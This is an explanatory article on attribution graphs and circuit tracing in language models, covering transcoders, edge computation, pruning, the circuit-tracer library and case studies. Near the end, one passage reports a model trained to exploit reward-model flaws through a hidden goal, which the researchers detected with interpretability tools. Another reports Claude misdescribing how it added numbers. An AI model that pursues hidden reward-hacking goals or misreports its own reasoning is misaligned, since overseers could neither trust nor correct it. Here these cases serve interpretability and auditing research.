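Training so many decoder vectors takes a lot of compute. A cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer model has about nine times as many decoder parameters as separate transcoders with the same number of features. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on a single H100 chip. One with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,800 hours. They still found that cross-layer transcoders use compute at least as efficiently as separate ones, because the cross-layer kind needs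 fewer features for the same performance.

The main benefit of a cross-layer transcoder is shorter paths. In one comparison, the average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps with one and 3.7 with separate transcoders. But if the model computes something through a chain of steps, a graph that collapses the chain won't show those steps.

### A stand-in for the model

The replacement model is the original model with each MLP's output replaced by the transcoder's prediction, while attention works as usual. Ameisen and colleagues tested the 18-layer version on text where the original predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. With the largest transcoder, the two models agreed on the most likely token half the time.

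One reason for the disagreement is that errors build up. A small error in one layer changes the input to the next, and the transcoder was trained only on the original model's activations. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) therefore distinguishes reconstruction (how closely a transcoder matches the MLP's output) from replacement (how closely the whole replacement model matches the original).

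To study a prompt, researchers build a local replacement model that matches the original model exactly on that prompt. They run the original model and, at every layer and token, subtract the transcoder's prediction from the real MLP output. They add this error to the prediction as a constant. For example, if the real output is (2.0, 1.0) and the prediction is (1.8, 1.1), the error is (0.2, −0.1).

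They also freeze the attention weights and the numbers the model uses to rescale the stream, keeping both at their values from the original run. With the attention weights fixed, a head's output is a linear function of the vectors it reads, and rescaling is division by a constant. The only nonlinear step left is each feature's activation function, so the input to any feature is a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the model.

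The exact match is not evidence that the transcoder is good. A transcoder that always predicted zero would also match after the correction, because the error terms would contain the MLPs' entire output. The graph would then explain none of what the MLPs did. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point but can diverge from it elsewhere.

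### Nodes and edges

An attribution graph has four types of node:

- Token nodes stand for the embeddings of the tokens in the prompt.
- Feature nodes stand for a feature that is active at a particular token, so a feature active at two tokens has two nodes.
- Error nodes stand for the corrections at each layer and token. Nothing feeds into them, because they are constants.
- Output nodes stand for the logits of likely next tokens.

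An edge from a source feature s to a target t has the weight

edge = aₛ × w(s→t)

The source's activation is aₛ. The virtual weight w(s→t) is how much the target's input would rise if the source's activation rose by 1 and nothing in between reacted. It comes from combining the source's decoder vectors, the frozen attention heads and the target's encoder vector, and isn't stored anywhere in the model.

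Suppose the source and target are at the same token, the source's decoder vector is (1, 2), and the target's encoder vector is (0.5, 0.5). Ignoring rescaling, the virtual weight is 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.5. If the source is at an earlier token, an attention head must carry its output to the target. A head that gives the source's token an attention weight of 0.4, and otherwise passes the vector on unchanged, contributes 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6. The full virtual weight is the sum over every such route and every layer that the source writes to before the target reads the stream.

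### The backward pass

There are too many routes to add up one at a time, but a backward pass gives the total. Developers normally use backward passes in training to calculate how a small change to each weight would affect the loss. Here, the software starts with the target's encoder vector, at the point where the target reads the residual stream, and works back towards the prompt through the stream and the frozen attention heads. It doesn't go through the MLPs, so it picks up only direct effects. An effect that passes through another feature appears in the graph as two edges.

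At each earlier layer and token position, the backward pass produces a vector that shows how a change to the residual stream there would affect the target's input. The virtual weight is the dot product of this vector with the source's decoder vector, summed over layers if the source writes to several. For token and error nodes, the software uses the embedding or the error vector in place of the decoder vector and does not multiply by an activation.

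The software computes every edge into one target with a single backward pass, then repeats this for each target. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) explain in *circuit-tracer* that some earlier methods instead reran the model once for each feature, with that feature switched off. Faster methods based on gradients gave only estimates. With everything frozen, the edges are exact, but they don't measure how a feature affects the attention weights.

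For an output node, the backward pass starts from the token's unembedding vector minus the average unembedding vector (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*). Subtracting the average removes whatever raises every logit equally, so the edges show what favours "Austin" over a typical token.

### Why one prompt at a time?

The part of a virtual weight that doesn't go through attention is the same for every prompt, so researchers could in principle use these weights to draw a single map of the replacement model. But Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the largest weights connect features that are never active together. This interference, as they call it, arises because millions of features share the same residual stream. For example, a feature that promotes the names of games had many of its strongest connections to features with no clear relation to games.

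Multiplying each weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features are active together gave more interpretable results. But a feature that reliably suppresses another will rarely be active at the same time, so the adjusted weight will be small even if the connection matters. Graphs for single prompts mostly avoid interference by including only features that are active on the prompt, so by default they also leave out suppressed features.

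### A worked example

Consider a target feature with three inputs:

| Source | Activation | Virtual weight | Edge | Share of input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 2/3 |
| Feature B | 4 | −0.25 | −1 | 2/9 |
| Error node | – | – | 0.5 | 1/9 |

The edges add up to 3 − 1 + 0.5 = 2.5, which is the target's input. If the target's threshold is below 2.5, its activation is also 2.5.

To compare the sources, the method divides the absolute value of each edge by the sum of the absolute values, 3 + 1 + 0.5 = 4.5, which gives the shares in the last column. The shares measure the size of each contribution but not its direction, so B has a share of 2/9 even though its contribution is negative.

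Now suppose that the output takes 60% of its input from the target and 40% directly from A. A's influence on the output is its direct share plus its share through the target:

0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.8

B's influence is 0.6 × 2/9, or about 0.13, and the error node's is 0.6 × 1/9, or about 0.07. In a full graph, A and B would have their own inputs, and the calculation would continue back to the tokens and error nodes.

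Real graphs have too many paths to follow by hand, so the software puts the shares in a matrix, P, with a row for each target and a column for each source. Multiplying P by itself gives the strength of all two-step paths, because matrix multiplication multiplies the shares along each path and adds up the paths between the same two nodes. P³ does the same for three-step paths. The influence matrix adds them all:

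Q = P + P² + P³ + … = (I − P)⁻¹ − I

I is the identity matrix. The series ends because edges only run forwards through the model, so no path can loop. In the example, the entry for A and the output is 0.4 in P, 0.4 in P² and zero in every higher power, so the sum is again 0.8. If the graph has several output nodes, the software averages a node's influence on them, weighted by each token's probability.

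Influence is useful for ranking nodes, but it doesn't measure the effect of removing one. Without A, the target's input would be −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, and the target would switch off. The output would then lose all its input, which came from the target and directly from A, even though A's influence is only 0.8.

### Pruning the graph

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Most of them hardly matter, so the software removes the least influential nodes and then the least influential edges.

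The software ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the fewest that account for at least 80% of the total. In the example, the influences are 0.8 for A, 0.6 for the target, 0.13 for B and 0.07 for the error node, which add up to 1.6. A accounts for 50% of the total, and A and the target together account for 87.5%, so the software keeps those two and drops B and the error node. The pruned graph is simpler, but it no longer shows that anything inhibited the target.

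An edge's score is its share of the input to the node it enters, multiplied by that node's influence on the output, so an edge that supplies nearly all of a node's input still gets a low score if the node has little influence. The default is to keep edges that account for 98% of the total score.

Ameisen and colleagues report that pruning typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500. The size of the pruned graph depends heavily on the threshold, which they chose by hand. For a prompt in which the model had to complete the acronym of an invented organisation, the International Advanced Security Group, the graph had 236 nodes at a threshold of 95%, 55 at 80% and 27 at 70%. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), which applies circuit tracing to linear probes, keeps edges that account for 95% of the effect, instead of the 98% used by Ameisen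 and colleagues.

Long prompts activate so many features that computing the whole graph and then discarding most of it would be wasteful. The software can instead start from the output nodes, find their inputs, and work backwards only from the features that seem most influential so far. Hanna and Ameisen stopped after 7,500 features.

### Grouping features by hand

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, and its features are unlabeled. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts on which it is active and the tokens it promotes. Features in early layers often respond to a particular word, and features in late layers often promote a particular word. Features in middle layers tend to be more abstract and harder to label.

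Labels can be wrong even for simple tasks. When studying addition, Ameisen and colleagues at first labeled a feature as representing any sum that ends in 5, but it was specific to adding a number that ends in 6 and one that ends in 9. The texts on which the feature was active didn't make the difference clear. The researchers noticed the mistake by plotting the feature's activity on every pair of two-digit numbers, which isn't possible for a concept like a harmful request.

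Researchers then combine related features into groups called supernodes. For example, when the prompt is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". Three features are active on "Digital", and they respond to the word in different contexts or with different capitalisation. Only the word's first letter matters for this prompt, and all three features feed the same later features, so the researchers treat them as one supernode. The simplified graph has three main paths, one each from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path leads to features that promote the word's first letter and then to features that promote "DAG".

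The software can also calculate edges between supernodes. For each feature in the target supernode, it adds up the shares of input that come from the source supernode. It then averages these sums, giving more weight to features that get more of their input from outside the target supernode.

Which features belong together depends on the question. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes grouped features that are active in similar contexts, and sometimes features that have similar effects or similar edges. They tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. Grouping therefore requires considerable judgement. Someone who expects a particular mechanism could group features in a way that makes the graph seem to show it, so a diagram of supernodes is weaker evidence than the edges of the ungrouped graph.

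Researchers have since tried to automate this step. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering method that reduces the work of labelling supernodes. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to label and group the features in 15 existing graphs, and the results are already useful. But the grouping does not use a feature's layer, its position in the prompt or its connections to other features, as a person might.

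### Running the method with circuit-tracer

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library, circuit-tracer, that lets anyone apply the method to open models. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed the library as part of Anthropic's fellowship programme. Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia, now maintains it.

The library doesn't train transcoders. A user needs an open model, a transcoder for every MLP in it, and a graphics processor (GPU) with enough memory. PyPI's *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability* lists the transcoders available in version 0.5.0:

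| Model | Parameters | Type of transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | Separate and cross-layer |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | Separate and cross-layer |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | Separate |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | Separate |
| GPT-OSS | 20 billion | Cross-layer |

The easiest way to make a graph is on the Neuronpedia website, which requires no code or hardware. A user chooses a model, types a prompt and gets an interactive graph in which a language model has labelled the features. Neuronpedia offered Gemma 2 and Qwen3-4B at first and added Gemma 3 in January 2026.

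People who want more control can run the library themselves. Hanna and colleagues recommend at least 15 GB of GPU memory for Gemma 2, which Google's free Colab service provides, and up to 40 GB for larger models. Transcoders are often much larger than the model they imitate, so the library keeps the decoder vectors on disk and loads them only when needed.

The user loads the model and its transcoders with one command and computes a graph with another. By default, the library traces back from the most likely next tokens, using enough to cover 95% of the probability but no more than ten. Computing a graph took Hanna and Ameisen seconds for the smallest Qwen3 model and a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter one. The user then prunes the graph and opens it in a browser, where clicking on a node shows its strongest connections and, for a feature, the texts on which it is most active. The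 user can also label features and group them into supernodes. To test whether the graph correctly predicts the effect of changing a feature, the user can have the library set that feature to a new value and rerun the model.

Since February 2026, Decode Research's *circuit-tracer* has also let users trace back from any direction in the model's final activations instead of a single token, according to its release notes. For example, users can trace the difference between the "Austin" and "Houston" logits to find out what makes a model prefer "Austin".

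To study a model that isn't on the list, researchers first have to train transcoders for it. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) introduced a library for training cross-layer transcoders that work in circuit-tracer. Training one with about a million features for Llama-3.2-1B took 17 hours on eight H100 chips. Its training activations took up about 4 terabytes after compression, instead of about 20. Graphs also take more compute when the transcoders are larger. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, which introduced Google DeepMind's transcoders for Gemma 3, suggests that users may prefer the version with about 16,000 features per layer to the one with 262,000, especially for the bigger models.

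Software bugs can also distort a graph. Some transcoders have a skip connection, which carries part of the MLP's input straight to the predicted output. Until version 0.3.1, released in January 2026, circuit-tracer left this part out when it calculated the error nodes, which made those nodes and their edges too large. Decode Research notes that the bug affected graphs for Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 made with such transcoders, so older versions of these graphs may understate the importance of the features.

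## What have attribution graphs found, and how were the findings tested?

Researchers have used attribution graphs to study how models add numbers, recall facts, write rhymes and decide whether to answer a question. The paths in a graph are only hypotheses about the real model until interventions support them.

The best-known cases come from Lindsey and colleagues' study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They estimate that graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published cases from those. The published cases cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and they show that certain mechanisms exist, but not how common they are.

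### How to test a path

Suppose a graph shows feature group A activating group B, which promotes the output. Suppressing A in the real model should weaken B and make the output less likely. Suppressing B should also make the output less likely, but leave A unchanged. Ameisen and colleagues usually suppress a group by multiplying its activations by −1 rather than setting them to zero.

Features in a cross-layer transcoder write to several layers, which makes them awkward to change. If researchers alter what a feature writes at layer 5, the MLP at layer 6 will react. If they also alter what the feature writes at layer 6, they may count the same effect twice. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They choose a range of layers and fix the output of each MLP in the range at

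original output + (M − 1) × a × d

Here a is the feature's original activation, d is its decoder vector for that layer, and M is the activation's multiplier. With an M of −1, the formula subtracts twice the feature's original contribution. MLPs after the range respond as usual, but attention weights keep their original values throughout.

This makes some of the tests trivial. Within the range, MLPs can't react to the intervention, so any effects on features there are direct effects already in the graph and are guaranteed to match it. After the range, the results can contradict the graph, because an indirect path in the graph may not exist in the real model, or a mechanism missing from the graph may overwhelm that path. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

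They also labelled and grouped the features before running the interventions, so they couldn't adjust the groups to fit the results. The sizes of the effects are less reliable. In one set of experiments, Ameisen and colleagues picked, for each group, the range of layers that reduced the output most, so those effects are best cases.

### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Claude's graph for the Dallas prompt contains both a two-step route through "Texas" and a shortcut straight from "Dallas" to "Austin".

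The swap from "Texas" to "California" supports the two-step route, and so do other interventions. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "capital" features, the features that promote naming a capital weakened, but the "Texas" features stayed largely unchanged. When they suppressed the features that promote naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. Swaps also worked for places that aren't US states, though some required a stronger intervention.

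These swaps show that Claude can get from a state to its capital at this point in its computation, but not how much of the original answer came through "Texas" rather than the shortcut.

The same pattern appears in a much smaller model, Gemma-2-2B. The Neuronpedia review by Lindsey and colleagues describes a graph for the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". In that graph, "Texas" features lead to features that promote "Austin", and other paths lead directly from "Dallas" to "Austin".

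### Adding 36 and 59

The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59 looks quite different from the method taught at school, which is to add 6 and 9, write down 5 and carry 1. One path works out the last digit, using a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. Other paths estimate the size of the answer, and one of them leads to a feature for sums near 92. If that estimate is correct to within five, the answer must be 95, because no other number in that range ends in 5.

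Features for particular pairs of digits are necessary because a feature's input is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers, so a feature can't detect a total in one step. Suppose a feature for "the sum is 5" had an input of 3 for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 are made up of the same four contributions, so they must also add up to 6, and at least one must be 3 or more. The feature would then also be active for a sum of 4 or 6. A feature for one pair of digits avoids this problem, and later features can combine several pairs into a total.

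Ameisen and colleagues tested whether the last-digit and estimate paths were separate, and found good evidence that they were. Suppressing the last-digit features of either number weakened the whole last-digit path but left the estimate mostly intact. Suppressing the features for the numbers' rough sizes weakened the estimate but did not affect the last digit.

The new answers are harder to explain. When the researchers suppressed the "ends in 6" features, the model confidently answered 98, and when they suppressed "ends in 9", it answered 91. The model might have added the remaining digit to itself in the first case, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but doing the same with 6 in the second case would have given 92. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into such numbers. Multiplying a feature by −1 adds the opposite of its normal output, which may favour some digits for reasons unrelated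 to addition.

The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 is also active outside arithmetic. In a list of academic citations, Lindsey and colleagues found it active just before the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 is 1995. When they replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected. In an astronomical table, the feature was active where the model was predicting the end time of a measurement that started at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes.

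When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude gave the wrong explanation. It described adding the ones and carrying the 1, but the graph for this conversation contained the same features as before, with no sign of carrying. Claude presumably learned to explain addition from texts written by people, and learned to do addition separately.

### Planning a rhyme

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,", Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph suggested that the model had planned the rhyme in advance. Lindsey and colleagues had expected it to improvise, choosing a rhyme only at the end of the second line.

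The attribution graph for the word "rabbit" traces back to important features at the newline token between the two lines. Features for the sound of "it" activate features for "rabbit" and "habit" there, before the model writes the second line. The "rabbit" features then contribute to the final word.

The researchers ran several tests:

- They suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected a feature for "green" at one token at a time. This changed the final word only when they did it at the newline.
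- They made a graph for the word "like", in the middle of the second line. The "rabbit" features at the newline promote features for comparisons, which in turn promote "like". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a transition that suited "habit" instead.
- They injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time, often after writing a line that led up to it, such as "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

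The second test is especially important because a model could store a rhyme in advance without using it to shape the rest of the line. The third test shows that a planned word can control a line in many poems, but not that the model normally plans a word in advance. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so either the transcoder missed some features or the model doesn't always plan.

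### Do other models plan ahead?

Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. They count a model as planning only if its representation of a future word causes it to write both that word ("forward planning") and a context that suits the word ("backward planning").

In the simplest test of planning, a model chooses between "a" and "an". After "Someone who handles financial records is", it should write "an", because the word after it is "accountant". Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably chose "an" when it was correct, while the two smallest models always chose "a". In the graphs, features for "accountant" activate features that promote "an". Setting planning features like those for "accountant" to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made "an" more likely where a model had failed to choose it. Neither change had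 much effect when "a" was correct, perhaps because "a" is the default.

The effect was much weaker when Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features. The planning features therefore work largely through intermediate features, as in the graphs, and not just by raising the score for "an" directly.

Rhyming couplets gave weaker results. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time. Near the end of the second line, features that represent the end of a line make the model attend back to the first line and retrieve the sound it has to match. When Hanna and Ameisen swapped the rhyme features at the end of the first line for those from another couplet, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time.

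To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from both the original second line and the one the model wrote after the swap. They then steered the model towards the new rhyme and let it finish each line. It produced the new rhyme about equally often for both lines, so the swap hadn't led the model to write a line that suited the new rhyme better. These models seem to keep track of the rhyme without planning the line around it.

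In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested larger models without using transcoders. Linear probes could predict the coming rhyme word from the activation at the newline in the largest Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models. They then replaced that activation with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the new lines ended with the other couplet's rhyme (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the replacement had almost no effect, and these models relied instead on the last word of the first line. The probe results alone would have suggested that all three models planned at the newline.

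The difference between model families also appears in individual features. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes a sparse autoencoder feature in Gemma 2 9B for words that rhyme with "night". The feature tends to be active on the last word of a couplet's first line and on the newline after it, but not on the newline after the second line, where there is nothing left to rhyme. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B doesn't respond to the newline in this way.

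Jacopin (2026, *Planning or Improvisation?*) repeated the steering experiment on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Steering had an effect at or just before the last token before the rhyme word, but none at the newline. Jacopin also steered at the newline and let the models write the whole line. With one transcoder for Gemma 2 2B, the injected word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 cases, but the rhyme at the end of the line didn't match it.

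Jacopin couldn't compute attribution graphs for these transcoders, so the experiment used features that directly promote a rhyme word. These may not be the features that represent a plan. Another test on Gemma 2 2B avoided this problem by replacing the whole activation at the newline, in every layer, with one from a poem with a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the intervention, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

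Jacopin's results, together with Ma and Rui's, suggest that planning at the newline is uncommon in small models and that size alone doesn't produce it. Jacopin's results don't contradict the findings on Claude, which is a much larger model.

### Recognising a name without knowing the answer

When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku apologised and said it couldn't find a record of such a person. When asked the same about Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball".

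Lindsey and colleagues traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features. Features that respond to any conversation between a user and an assistant activate this group, so declining to answer seems to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names also activate it, and those features seem to be on by default whenever a name appears.

On the Michael Jordan prompt, features for known people and known answers suppress both groups. The researchers found this by tracing the inputs to the "can't answer" features, which were weak or inactive on that prompt.

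Several interventions gave the expected results. Activating the "known answer" features for Michael Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport, such as chess. Suppressing them for Michael Jordan sometimes produced words that suggest doubt, such as "Hypothetical". However, activating the "unknown name" features for Michael Jordan didn't make the model refuse. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

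The same features may explain some hallucinations. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. It declined to name one by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of Lindsey's co-authors. Several "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy, but none were for Batson. Karpathy's name may have activated these features because it was familiar, leading Claude to give an answer.

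When the researchers strongly suppressed these features on the Karpathy prompt, the model eventually refused to answer, which shows that the features help prevent a refusal. It does not show that they caused the mistake, because suppressing them also made the model less certain about Michael Jordan, where its answer was correct. The contrast between Karpathy and Batson is better evidence that they caused it, but it is only one pair of names.

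### A circuit that researchers already knew

Researchers can test a new method on a mechanism already studied by other means. GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, can complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. In 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien found MLP neurons in the model that lower the scores of years before the starting year and raise the scores of later ones.

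*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, applied attribution graphs to the same task. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features and made a graph for the 1711 prompt. It then calculated how much each of the most influential features raised or lowered the score of every possible end year, for every possible starting year.

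Many of the features were relevant to the task, but they looked less like a general comparison than the neurons had:

- One feature promotes high numbers, especially those above 60, for almost any starting year. It would promote 62 even after a starting year of 90.
- Another contributes only when the starting year is between 06 and 14, and promotes years from about 10 to 30.
- A third contributes only when the starting year is 11.
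- A fourth favours low numbers, which seems to work against the task.
- A fifth promotes even numbers after an odd starting year. In ordinary text, it is most active before the second half of contrasting pairs, such as "pros and cons".

Part of the difference may arise because Goodfire selected features using a single prompt, whereas the earlier researchers combined results from many. A graph for 1711 will include features specific to 11, and other starting years may have their own. Another possible explanation, from the Neuronpedia review by Lindsey and colleagues, is that training a transcoder to use few features at a time makes it more likely to split a general rule into special cases. Goodfire calculated the features' direct contributions instead of intervening on them, so we can't tell from its results whether GPT-2 itself uses these special cases.

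Other replications did include interventions. For example, the review describes features in Llama 3.2 1B that mark the end of a clause. They help the model interpret fragments such as "Because the suspect changed the file", which could continue with "he was arrested" or "was discarded". Intervening on these features changed how the model continued the sentence.

### Newer models and safety audits

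*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends attribution graphs to models that take images as well as text. Human experts work out the final circuit from each graph. Anthropic tried attribution graphs as a practical tool in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, according to the model's *System Card* (2026).

Lindsey and colleagues studied a model with the same kind of hidden goal as the one in Anthropic's auditing game. The goal was to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, including a preference for chocolate in recipes. Asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". In the graph, features for the supposed flaws promoted this answer less strongly than features for recipes in general, apparently because the model had also learned a simple habit of recommending chocolate. Even so, suppressing the features for the flaws changed the answer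 to "vegetables", so a path that looks weak in a graph can still determine the output.

The researchers already knew this model's hidden goal. They caution that if a model's goals were unknown, a graph with no sign of a problem would be only very modest evidence of safety, because the method could easily have missed one.

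## What do attribution graphs leave out?

The original attribution graphs treat attention weights as fixed, so they can show that information moved from one token to another, but not why the model attended to the earlier token.

This makes little difference for some prompts, but Ameisen and colleagues found that it made their graphs essentially useless for others. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from "Sally" features on the earlier token to the output, which shows only that the model wrote "Sally" because "Sally" was in the text. Older research had already explained this kind of repetition better, by identifying attention heads, called induction heads, that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to whatever came after it.

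A multiple-choice question causes the same problem. When Haiku is asked when World War II ended and given the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, it answers "B". The graph traces this answer back to the letter B in the question but leaves out the step in which the model selects 1945. Ameisen and colleagues searched manually and found three features that the graph had not pointed to. These features are active on correct answers, and interventions showed that they were crucial.

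Freezing attention is still common. Hanna and Ameisen did it in their 2026 study of planning, for example.

### Explaining an attention score

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, proposed a remedy. The query and key that give a head's raw attention score are both linear functions of the residual stream, so researchers can write the score as

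score = x_qᵀ W x_k

Here x_q and x_k are the stream vectors at the query and key positions, and W combines the head's query and key matrices. A sparse autoencoder breaks each vector into features, plus a constant and an error. If aᵢ is the strength of feature i at the query position, cⱼ is the strength of feature j at the key position, and d is a feature's direction, multiplying out gives

score = sum over all pairs of aᵢ cⱼ (dᵢᵀ W dⱼ) + terms with constants and errors

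Suppose a feature for aunts has a strength of 2 at the second "Aunt". At "Sally", a feature for the names of aunts and uncles has a strength of 3, and a feature for first names has a strength of 4. If the values in brackets are 0.5 and 0.25, the two pairs of features contribute 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 and 2 × 4 × 0.25 = 2, for a score of 5. Without the feature for the names of aunts and uncles, the score would be 2.

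With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 pairs for every head and every pair of tokens, so researchers also need to know which heads matter. Kamath and colleagues therefore calculate how much each head contributes to each edge, which they call its head loading. For a source feature s and a target feature t in the next layer, the loading of head h is

aₛ aₜ (vₜᵀ M_h vₛ) × A_h

The a's are the features' strengths and the v's are their directions. M_h is the matrix that transforms what the head carries, and A_h is the head's attention weight between the two tokens.

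This calculation is impractical in a graph made with transcoders, because an edge can span many layers. In a model with ten heads per layer, information crossing five layers can stay in the residual stream or pass through one of ten heads at each layer. That gives 11⁵, or 161,051, routes, before counting the different tokens it could pass through. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers.

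### From Aunt Sally to bananas

On the Aunt Sally prompt, the method revealed two steps. At the first "Sally", some heads match a feature for first names with a feature for titles on the previous token, and copy the information that the previous token was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names, especially the name of an aunt or uncle.

To test the second step, the researchers selected the heads with the highest loadings, between 3% and 10% of all heads. They removed the features for names of aunts and uncles from "Sally" only when calculating those heads' attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. They needed to change so many heads partly because other heads seem to compensate. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough.

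On the multiple-choice question, the important heads attend to tokens with "correct answer" features, especially when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues supported this account by suppressing the features on option B and injecting them into A or C. They couldn't fully explain how the model recognises 1945 as correct, because error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens.

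The most surprising case was a question about the colour of a banana. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked if it is yellow and "No" when asked if it is red. The researchers found no clear evidence for the expected explanation, that the model recalls the colour of bananas and compares it with the colour in the question. In both versions, features on "banana" feed into the features that lead to the answer, but the differences between those inputs don't explain why the answers differ.

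The difference is in which attention heads attend from the colour to "banana". Those the researchers call concordance heads do so when the two match, and discordance heads do so when they don't. When the researchers replaced "yellow" with "red" only in the queries of these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also seem to check sums. They distinguish "18+5=23" from the incorrect "18+6=23", again with no clear sign that the model works out the total first. A graph that adds all the heads together would hide this mechanism even if every feature in it had the right label.

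Kamath and colleagues describe these few case studies of one model as first attempts. Another limitation is that residual-stream autoencoders, unlike transcoders, don't replace the MLPs' nonlinear step, so edges that pass through an MLP are no longer linear. These edges may hold only for activations very close to those on the original prompt.

The method also explains attention scores rather than attention weights, which depend on the scores of other tokens too. If "Sally" has a score of 5 and the only other token has a score of 3, softmax gives "Sally" 88% of the attention. If the other token has a score of 7, "Sally" gets 12%, although its own score is the same. The researchers can calculate the scores at every position, but they have to search by hand for the features that keep attention away from other tokens.

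### Replacing the attention layers

Analysing one head at a time can also be misleading if several heads share a task. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of such sharing in Anthropic's 18-layer model. They trained features that combinations of heads could carry from one token to another. When they limited each feature to a single head, they typically needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same reconstruction error.

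OpenMOSS, a research team at Fudan University, replaces attention layers as well as MLPs. Its replacement for attention, called Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), works like a large set of very simple attention heads, only a few of which are active at a time. A graph from this "complete replacement model" has both Lorsa nodes and the usual transcoder nodes. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* explains that selecting a Lorsa node shows which pairs of query and key features contributed most to its attention. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced that Neuronpedia can make these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, including one for the Dallas prompt.

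Replacing more of the model creates more opportunities for error. Kamath and colleagues chose autoencoders on the residual stream because, when they tried other ways to represent attention layers with learned features, errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated the graphs.

Another option is to retrain the model to simplify its attention. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) did this with GPT-2 and compared ten pruned attribution graphs. To account for 90% of the attribution carried by attention, the retrained model needed 16.1 times fewer token pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads. The graphs are easier to read, but they describe the retrained model, which may work differently from the original.

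### Tracing attention without a replacement

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) introduced ACC++, a method that needs no transcoders or autoencoders. It uses singular value decomposition to split each attention head's matrix W into pairs of directions, one for the query and one for the key. Earlier parts of the model can influence the head's attention through each pair. A "signal" is what one earlier component, such as a head or an MLP, writes along one of these directions.

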